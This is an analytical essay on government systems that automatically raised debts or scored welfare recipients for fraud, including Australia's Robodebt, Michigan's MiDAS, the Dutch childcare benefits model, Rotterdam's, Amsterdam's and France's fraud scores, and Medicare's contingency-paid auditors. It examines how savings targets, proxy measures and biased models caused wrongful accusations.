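The government budgeted to save A$4.772 billion from 2014–15 to 2021–22. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, for a net loss of A$565 million. Other accounts give smaller forecasts. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, for example, cites A$1.5 billion over five years for the original package of measures. The Commission found that officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

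The scheme continued for years despite legal challenges. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt and told the department to use fortnightly salary records in that case. The department didn't appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, other recipients were unlikely to learn of it. The Department of Social Services initially withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. In 2018 a law firm sent that department new advice, which the department left in draft and never acted on. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave an opinion on averaging. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages that November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

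### The cost of putting Robodebt right

The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In 2020, the government reduced to zero the debts that were based on averaging, according to an overview from the financial regulator APRA (2024). The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

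The first class action settlement, in 2021, provided A$112 million in interest and legal costs, but offered no payment to almost a third of the roughly 648,000 group members (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). Evidence from the Royal Commission later led to a new settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

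The new settlement is worth A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably excludes the cost of running the scheme. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

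### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud (FOX 17, 2016). According to Bridge Michigan, the state had designed the system to find fraud without human oversight.

When MiDAS detected a conflict in a claim, it could send the claimant a questionnaire about the facts and about possible intentional misrepresentation (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). Intent matters because records can conflict without fraud, for example when an employer enters the wrong date or a claimant misunderstands a question. But the system could issue a fraud finding without an employee judging the claimant's intent, so in practice claimants had to prove that they were honest.

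Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a demand for $15,000 before interest. The state also seized wages and tax refunds. The penalties went into a separate fund, which grew rapidly while MiDAS was making these decisions. False findings increased the fund as much as true ones did, so its growth could be mistaken for success against fraud.

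The Associated Press (2017) reports that the state's own review found errors in 93% of the cases decided by computer. A wider review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 of these cases, or roughly 70% (WKAR, 2017). The lower rate may mean that decisions involving staff were more accurate.

Michigan refunded $20.8 million, dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and spent another $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. The agency had said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the system.

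Michigan has also been too lax about fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found the agency had undercalculated penalties about half the time and might have missed $840 million. A state has good reason to pursue real fraud, but when auditors judge an agency by the penalties it missed, the agency also has a reason to impose doubtful ones.

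### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government reimburses part of what parents spend on formal childcare. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A single branch of the tax authority awards and pays the benefit, checks that parents follow the rules, and recovers overpayments.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority launched a system to catch benefit fraud early, according to a news article filed with the Maryland General Assembly. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the system's risk classification model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, and officials used the scores to decide which parents to check further. An inaccurate application isn't necessarily fraudulent, since parents have to give details of their income and childcare that can easily be wrong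 or change.

Nationality was one of the model's risk factors. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely on average to face checks or other enforcement. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the differences were greater for some kinds of enforcement. These selection rates don't show how often each group made mistakes.

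NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the Dutch tax authority still held dual nationality records for 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the processing unlawful and discriminatory. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

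The model also gave high risk scores to many poor families. Of the 1,000 highest-risk applications, 82.3% came from households with incomes below €20,000, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. Judging how disproportionately the model flagged these households would require knowing what share of all applicants had such low incomes.

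Bad data made selection worse. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the tax authority kept secret blacklists that included unsubstantiated fraud suspicions, and being on one raised a parent's risk score. People couldn't find out why they were on a list or defend themselves, so an official's unfounded suspicion could lead to years of extra checks.

Parents whom the authority selected had to document their childcare costs and show that they had paid their own share. If they fell slightly short, the authority could demand the whole benefit back. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year, the benefit covers 80% of it and a parent can prove payments of only €14,800. The parent would owe €160 if the authority recovered only the benefit on the missing €200, but €12,000 if it recovered the whole benefit.

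The government also expected the money recovered to cover the cost of the extra work on fraud. If a check in this example costs €500, recovering only the €160 overpayment loses €340, but recovering the whole benefit brings in €11,500 after costs. The harsh recovery rule therefore made small mistakes worth pursuing, and the need to cover costs gave officials a reason to keep the rule.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that experts criticised the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, for upholding judgments against parents. The government has since offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and assesses larger losses separately. Redress has been slow, and BTW Media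 cautions that official progress figures don't prove that every affected family has received full compensation.

The tax authority stopped using the model after a report by the consultancy KPMG. Several Dutch cities, however, have used their own fraud scores for welfare claims. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

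### Counting unchallenged debts as correct

Like the IRS with unanswered audits, a benefit agency may count an accusation that nobody answers as a confirmed debt. Let t be the share of accused people who really owe money, and r the share of the wrongly accused who manage to clear themselves. If everyone else ends up with a debt, the agency's recorded success rate is:

t + (1 − t)(1 − r)

| Share who really owe money | Recorded success if 40% of the wrongly accused clear themselves | Recorded success if 90% do |
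|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 68% | 28% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% |

An agency could therefore report finding debts through 60% of its letters even if none of the recipients owed anything. It could raise this success rate by making the letters harder to answer, without finding any more overpayments.

In Australia, the share of letters that led to a debt was a misleading measure of accuracy. The department said that about 80% of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. The other 20%, which critics called an error rate, were cases where the review ended without a debt, so most of the false debts would have been among the 80% that the department counted as correct. If 40% of the wrongly accused cleared themselves, in line with the response rate in the pilot, the 80% figure would be consistent with only half the people owing anything. The true share is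 unknown, and many of those who did owe money may have received a bill for the wrong amount.

In 2017 the department redesigned the process and, for several months, stopped applying averages to people who hadn't completed a review. Under the new process, about 48% of people who received an initial letter ended up with no debt. The letters may have been going to different people by then, but a change this large suggests that the earlier success rate depended heavily on how the department treated unfinished cases.

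Michigan provides a more direct test, because its wider review looked only at people who hadn't appealed. An agency that took their silence as agreement would have counted all of these findings as correct, but the review upheld only about 30%. People may not appeal because they never saw the notice, didn't understand it or couldn't afford a lawyer. Michigan's auditors found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud.

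Payment isn't good evidence that a debt was real either. Some of the 381,000 Australians who repaid money did so under pressure from debt collectors. The collectors worked on commission and got extra time to pursue a debt if they secured part of it. In these records, a false debt looked more successful if the person paid it than if they ignored it.

Successful challenges didn't necessarily correct the figures. When an Australian tribunal rejected an averaged debt, the department dealt with that case but kept using the method for everyone else, although the tribunal's reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of debts.

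### Which harms came from the savings objective

If each agency had known exactly what every person had earned, spent and been paid, and had still tried to recover as much money as possible, Australia's false debts would not have arisen. Their immediate cause was therefore an unlawful and inaccurate decision rule, not the aim of recovering overpayments. An annual income figure can be correct without showing what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so bad data wasn't the main problem.

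The savings target does help explain why officials adopted the averaging rule and kept it. The Commission described a powerful drive for savings, in which staff felt they had to get the proposal done and were reluctant to deliver bad news. Once the government had included the expected savings in its budget, dropping averaging would have left a shortfall. The influence of the savings target is hard to separate from political pressure, since ministers were demanding the savings.

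Governments often set savings targets without running unlawful schemes, so a target can't be the whole explanation. The Commission also blamed officials who concealed legal advice, lawyers who lacked independence and oversight bodies that failed to intervene. It found that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given the public a different impression.

Robodebt also failed at the government's stated aim of saving money, making a net loss even before the class action payments. A department that measured actual savings would have had a reason to stop. Forecasts and recorded debts had become a proxy for savings, and officials protected those numbers after evidence emerged that the savings weren't real.

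In Michigan, a system that always identified fraud correctly would have prevented the about 44,000 false findings that the state later reversed, but it would not have changed the size of the penalties for people who had committed fraud. The evidence that a desire for revenue caused the errors is weaker than in Australia. The growing penalty fund gave the state a financial reason to tolerate the errors, but the state's review measured how often the findings were wrong and did not examine why officials had trusted the system.

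The Dutch case is different because a perfectly accurate system could have made parts of it worse. It would have cleared parents whom the authority had falsely accused of fraud, but it would also have found every parent with €200 of unproven costs, and the authority could then have demanded the whole benefit back from each of them. Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination but would not have reduced those bills. Officials pursued small mistakes partly because fraud work was expected to pay for itself, and the recovery rule made the consequences so severe.

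The parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 also identified causes beyond the model. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says it found that those in power had been blind to people, justice and rights. According to BTW Media, it blamed a combination of political pressure for tougher enforcement, laws that left officials little discretion, an agency that treated signals as suspicion, and courts that upheld harsh outcomes.

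Appeals failed in a different way in each place. Dutch parents could go to court but lost under the prevailing reading of the law. Australians could win, but the rulings stayed private and didn't bind the department in other cases. In Michigan, tens of thousands of people with false findings never appealed. Adding a right of appeal would therefore not have fixed any of the three systems.

### Pursuing the same savings with lawful evidence

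If Australia had still aimed to recover as much money as possible but had obtained salary records before raising a debt, as the tribunal directed in 2017, each review would have cost more and found less debt. Suppose the department checks 1,000 mismatches at $300 each, and people who owe money owe $2,000 on average. If 20% owe something, the checks recover $400,000 and cost $300,000. If only 10% do, the checks lose $100,000. The department would have to concentrate on the mismatches most likely to reflect real debts, and it could estimate the share of people who owe money by checking a few hundred random cases.

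Averaging hid this trade-off because it made each extra debt seem almost free to raise. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that agencies document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from compliance measures. It also recommends that papers for ministers include any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation. Had agencies done both, Cabinet would have seen a legal objection and a much less certain savings forecast.

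In Michigan, the agency would have needed evidence of intent as well as of the overpayment to establish fraud lawfully. Under that standard, it could still have asked people to repay money they had received by mistake, but it would have imposed far fewer penalties. Even if Dutch officials had selected parents without using nationality, they could still have ruined families over small errors unless the authority also limited recovery to the amount in error.

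Some problems would remain even if every debt were accurate. An agency that counts only the money it recovers has no reason to look for people it has underpaid, or to consider whether collecting a small debt is worth the distress. Australia sent debts of as little as A$20 to collectors, according to Money magazine, and in 2016 it abolished the six-year limit on recovering social security debts. Both practices could increase the money recovered from genuine overpayments, but abolishing the limit also exposed people to demands about payments they had received many years earlier.

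## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France

Robodebt and MiDAS turned mismatched records into debts. Other benefit systems only rank people for investigation and leave the decision about money to staff, as the Dutch childcare benefits model did. These fraud scores are trained on the results of past investigations, so they predict what investigators recorded, which may not be fraud.

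### What an investigation result records

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, classes a false declaration as fraud only if the claimant made it on purpose, according to its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). In 2025 its checks found €1.27 billion in overpayments, and it classed €508.8 million as fraud. Most of the overpaid money therefore seems to have come from mistakes or from cases where the agency couldn't establish intent.

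An investigator can also find something wrong that cost the public nothing. The cases below are made up.

| Claimant | What the investigator finds | Fraud? | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hid a job for a year | Yes | €6,000 overpaid |
| B | Reported a pay rise two months late | No | €300 overpaid |
| C | Forgot to report that a partner's wages had stopped | No | €900 underpaid |
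| D | Gave an old address | No | None |

All four cases count the same if the label is "the investigator found something". If most findings resemble B and D, the model will mainly predict who has trouble keeping their paperwork up to date.

The three systems used different labels. Rotterdam marked past cases as "yes fraud" or "no fraud", although the city's account suggests that the fraud label covered many kinds of unreported change. Amsterdam's label was whether staff judged that an application deserved an investigation. France's system predicts overpayments above a set amount, which is the closest of the three to money lost but doesn't depend on intent.

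### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. It investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to send in bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED reconstructed the system in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city handed over the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed the training data without names. The model is a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, and each tree corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. The 315 inputs included age, sex, language skills, and caseworkers'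 comments on people's appearance.

To isolate the effect of a trait, the reporters made two copies of the data that differed only in that trait. For example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in the other. They then scored both copies and compared how many people in each passed a high-risk cut-off, set at the top tenth of scores.

| Comparison | How many times as likely to pass the cut-off |
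|---|---|
| Weak Dutch and strong Dutch, other traits unchanged | 2.2 |
| Women and men, other traits unchanged | 1.25 |
| People with and without financial problems, no adjustment for other traits | More than 2 |
| Mothers with financial problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Some gaps between groups came mostly from traits other than the one that defined the group. Parents, for example, were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but when the reporters set everyone's number of children to one, the figure was only 1.09.

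Age was the most important input, and younger people scored higher. The evidence for this was thin, because the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The training data covered 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED article republished by PS News (2023).

The way the city had chosen those cases could also bias the model. Some came from random draws, others from anonymous tips or from sweeps of a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Suppose that women and men break the rules equally often, but most investigations of women start with tips that are right 60% of the time, and most investigations of men start with sweeps that find a violation 30% of the time. The model would then rate women as about twice as risky.

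Investigators had found rule violations in about half of the training cases, but in only 21% of a random sample. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that means a hit rate of about 32%, about 68% of the people it selected had not broken a rule.

The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at its ROC curve, which plots the share of rule-breakers a model flags against the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. The two assessments are compatible. On the same figures, flagging the top tenth of recipients would flag 15% of the rule-breakers and about 9% of the others, while flagging a random tenth would flag 10% of each group.

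The reconstruction can't show whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcome of each case. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings on bias. It paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city had changed the inputs four times without eliminating the bias. The code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it never used it.

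### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The system would screen new welfare applications in place of caseworkers and pass suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

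Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests of the city's model, Smart Check. The newsroom designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that staff had applied the "investigation-worthy" label subjectively.

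The city also had to decide what fairness meant. The results below, for the original model, show why the choice of definition mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

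By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, and by the other three it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. The measures disagree because the groups had different shares of investigation-worthy cases. If w is that share, then:

share of all applicants wrongly flagged = (1 − w) × share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating

The figures imply that w was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. When w differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all these definitions at once. The city chose to equalise the second measure in the table, so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations.

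The original model failed this test because it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and the label, and the gap almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't tested for that.

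Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city dropped age and several other inputs on the council's advice. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

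In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live welfare applications through Smart Check. The model increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In the first tests, it had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often.

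The project team wanted another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the correction failed on live applicants

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If the two populations differ only in that share, the odds that a live application is worth investigating are:

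live odds = score odds × [w_live / (1 − w_live)] / [w_train / (1 − w_train)]

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Applications that deserved an investigation made up 50% of the training data but 7% of real applications, so an application with a score of 0.56 had about a 9% chance of deserving one. It would need a score of about 0.93 for that chance to reach 50%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

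The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balances the errors in one set of files, and the balance can fail when the applicants change. In an invented example, 20% of non-Western applicants with nothing wrong have several addresses and 5% have large assets. For Western applicants with nothing wrong, the figures are 5% and 20%, and no one in either group has both traits. A model that flags only people with several addresses would wrongly flag 20% of the non-Western group and 5% of the Western group. A corrected model that flags either trait would wrongly flag 25% of each. If only 10% of the next year's non-Western applicants with nothing wrong have several addresses, the corrected model will wrongly flag 15% of them and still wrongly flag 25% of the Western group.

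This may partly explain the change in bias by nationality in Amsterdam, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias by sex reversed. The city never corrected for sex, and the original model had wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Perhaps the mix of applicants had changed by 2023, or staff judged live cases differently from the old ones, which they had rechecked without consequences for the applicants.

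The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The same relative gap of 22% would be much less likely to occur by chance if the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women.

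The fairness constraints in the tax simulation failed in a similar way, since they produced equality in the training data but not among the people selected.

### France's overpayment score

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, oversees 101 local offices that pay 13.8 million households. Since the 2010s, it has used scores to choose whom to check, according to Amnesty International (2024), which published a translation of a legal challenge to the system. The current version, from January 2026, estimates which households are most likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months, according to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

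Even perfect predictions of this target would concentrate checks on poorer households, partly because of the threshold. A household that receives €100 a month or less can't be overpaid by more than €600 in six months, however badly it misreports its income. Larger payments tend to go to people with low incomes, disabilities or several children.

Unstable lives also create more chances for error. If a claimant has to report n changes a year and gets each one wrong with probability q, the chance of at least one error is:

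1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, someone with one change a year has a 5% chance of an error, and someone with eight has a 34% chance. A temporary worker whose wages vary from month to month can therefore be a higher risk than an equally honest and careful salaried employee. The new model's inputs include self-employment, income relative to the minimum wage, and how often someone has moved on and off the minimum-income benefit.

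CNAF defends the score as a limited tool for paying people the right amount, and says the score prompted less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024. But most of those 31.5 million checks were automatic comparisons of records. The score prompted 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks by staff, or about 160,000. That figure covers both requests for documents and home visits, so the share for home visits alone could be quite different.

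CNAF also says that staff make the final decision to check someone. It left nationality, sex, address and past checks out of the new model, and kept a logistic regression because people can see how much weight each input has. It set up an ethics committee in 2025 and has published the code. But it considers using claimants' economic situation unavoidable, which is probably right as long as the target is large overpayments.

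### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that CNAF processes a disproportionate amount of personal data, breaches European limits on automated decisions, and discriminates indirectly against some groups. A later brief, published by the social workers' association ANAS, adds that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination.

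Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading it, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The group wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would apply across the EU.

The claimants challenged a decision that CNAF made in 2024, when it still used a version of the model from 2018. CNAF has since replaced that version, and the code it has published is for the new one. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the internal study covered both versions and that CNAF hadn't yet answered a request for the old code. A ruling against the 2018 version might not settle whether the new one is lawful.

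The union federation Solidaires, which published the claimants' statement, reported that the claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling seems to have followed by early December.

An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would ban agencies from selecting people for checks by family situation, income or the benefits they receive. It lists single motherhood, disability benefit and changes of rent among the traits that lead to checks. None of these three traits appears by name in CNAF's lists of inputs for 2026, although income and benefit amounts do.

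### Scores compared with tips and hunches

The strongest argument for scoring is that agencies will investigate people anyway, and their other ways of choosing whom to investigate can be worse. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant. Caseworkers later chose whom to refer for investigation, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

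French police request several thousand benefit checks a year and don't have to justify them, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The group says these requests particularly affect young people from ethnic minorities, and it has documented checks on protesters arrested at a demonstration. It is also suing over this practice, so it isn't a neutral source, but police could clearly abuse the power to request checks without giving reasons.

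Based on Rotterdam's figures, even a weak model could spare some people a needless investigation. To find 210 people who had broken a rule, the city would have had to investigate about 1,000 people chosen at random, but only about 670, or 330 fewer, with a model that was 50% better than random selection. However, there are no published figures on how the model compared with tips or caseworkers.

In Amsterdam's internal testing, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but this advantage disappeared in the pilot. The pilot result is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could not be compared directly.

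The value of the fraud CNAF detected rose by almost 45% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of cases stayed about the same. CNAF credits better targeting, but a specialist national unit identified the targets that accounted for 30% of the fraud found in 2025, and CNAF doesn't report the score's contribution separately.

These cases suggest that scores are easier to test than human judgment. Reporters could change Rotterdam's data so that everyone was recorded as having weak Dutch and then rerun the model, a test nobody can run on a caseworker. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias because it needed a benchmark for its Smart Check model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that when the city dropped the model, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. However, a city could test its caseworkers against random checks without using a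 score to select anyone.

### People who are underpaid or never claim

The French score predicts whether a household has been overpaid by more than €600. If the purpose is to pay people correctly, the size of the error matters in either direction. Under the current target, finding a household that received €700 too much counts as a success for the model, but a household that received €2,000 too little counts the same as one paid correctly.

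CNAF says the model also helps identify people it owes money. Its checks found €408.9 million in underpayments in 2025, but the proportion of underpayments varies widely by type of check.

| Type of check, 2025 | Number | Overpayments found | Underpayments found | Underpayments as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic comparison of records | 27.5 million | €242.8 million | €200.2 million | 45% |
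| Request for documents | 1.6 million | €607.2 million | €152.0 million | 20% |
| Interview or home visit | 83,196 | €420.0 million | €56.7 million | 12% |

Underpayments make up almost half of the errors found by automatic checks, which cover claimants broadly, but only an eighth of those found by interviews and home visits. One would expect this difference if staff choose people for these because they suspect an overpayment. The evidence is only suggestive, since each type of check examines different things and the score prompts only a minority of checks.

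Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to prevent people from receiving "too much or too little income for too long". A model trained to predict "yes fraud" is poorly suited to finding people who receive too little. An agency could correct this by also training on underpayments, if investigators looked for and recorded them.

People who never claim benefits are a harder problem, because they have no file to score. Smart Check covered only applicants, and the other two systems covered only people already receiving benefits. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such an algorithm would need data from outside the benefit system, such as wage records, and would raise its own privacy objections.

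France has started to use wage records to prevent both overpayments and underpayments. Since March 2025, CNAF has sent prefilled income declarations to the 6.4 million people who receive the minimum-income benefit or a top-up for low earners. Recipients approve 96% of these unchanged, although some may approve wrong figures without checking them. Thomas Desmoulins, who runs checks and anti-fraud work at CNAF, expects checks to find less in 2026 and 2027 as a result, and welcomes this as one of the reform's aims.

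## Medicare reviewers paid from the money they save

Debt collectors in the Robodebt scheme worked on commission, but officials decided who owed money. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has hired private firms to decide whether treatments meet its rules. The firms earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when they reject a treatment, so their income depends on the proxy, money saved.

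### How recovery auditors choose claims

Medicare's recovery auditors look for improper payments after a patient is treated. Four firms began this work nationally around 2010, each in its own region. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) studied what happened after 2011, when Medicare first let the firms reclaim payments for unnecessary hospital stays.

Each firm ran its own algorithm on Medicare claims to flag likely errors, such as missing documents, wrong billing codes or unnecessary care. In 95% of audits of hospital stays, a nurse or other medical reviewer then requested the patient's records and decided whether Medicare had paid the wrong amount. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment.

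The auditing firm earned between 9% and 12.5% of the money Medicare reclaimed. It lost its fee for a claim if the hospital appealed and won, but a mistaken finding that the hospital accepted earned the firm the same fee as a correct one.

Short stays were an obvious target. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for most admissions, however long the patient stays, so short ones are very profitable. The hospital can instead keep a patient for observation, which counts as outpatient care. Observation probably costs the hospital about the same as a short admission, but Medicare pays two to three times as much for the admission.

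The amount auditors reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012, and hospitals appealed. Shi's appendix to the study (2023) reports that appeals reaching administrative judges rose by 500% between 2011 and 2013, and that 800,000 were waiting by mid-2014. Medicare then offered hospitals 68% of the disputed money if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals gave up almost 350,000 appeals in return for $1.5 billion, so nobody ruled on whether those findings were right, and Medicare had already paid the auditors' fees.

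Medicare also restricted what the firms could audit. From 2013, they could not question the need for a stay that spanned two midnights. Medicare paused almost all of the audits in 2014, and it allowed far fewer audits of hospital stays when those resumed in late 2015.

### What the audits saved

Auditors choose hospitals that look likely to have errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between audit regions. In 2011, auditors examined 1.44% of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital, but an average of 5.42% at its neighbours in Kansas. To keep the peculiarities of individual hospitals from skewing the results, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, then followed the hospitals from 2007 to 2015.

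Hospitals where auditors examined one percentage point more of admissions in 2011 were admitting about 2% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6%, while longer stays barely changed. The table shows the effect of that extra percentage point on an average hospital up to 2015. The second column assumes that Medicare kept all the money it demanded instead of returning 68% of it.

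| Per hospital | With the settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Money recovered | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Savings from admissions deterred | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Total savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings due to deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospital's compliance costs | $455,000 | $455,000 |

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-off rise in administrative costs in 2011, partly for software that checks whether a patient's admission meets Medicare's rules. Medicare saved between $3.80 and $4.70 for every dollar of reviewers' fees and hospitals' costs combined. Neither this ratio nor the one based on fees alone includes what the government spent on hearing appeals.

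To find out whether patients were harmed, Shi used the two-midnights rule. Someone who reaches an emergency department at 1 a.m. is less likely to stay for two midnights than someone who arrives at 11 p.m., so the rule made auditors more likely to examine the 1 a.m. patient's stay. In Florida, admissions fell among people who arrived just after midnight compared with those who arrived just before. Among patients of moderate severity, they fell by as much as 25%, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

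This is good evidence that a crude money objective can have some benefit. The auditors weren't paid to protect patients' health, yet the admissions they deterred seem to have been mostly of low value. They weren't paid for deterrence either, although it produced most of the savings, as it did in the tax audits. When a hospital learned to avoid doubtful admissions, its auditor had fewer errors to find. Admissions stayed down after the audits slowed, so Shi suggests that Medicare could monitor hospitals aggressively at first and then ease off, which a firm that depends on contingency fees would have little reason to propose.

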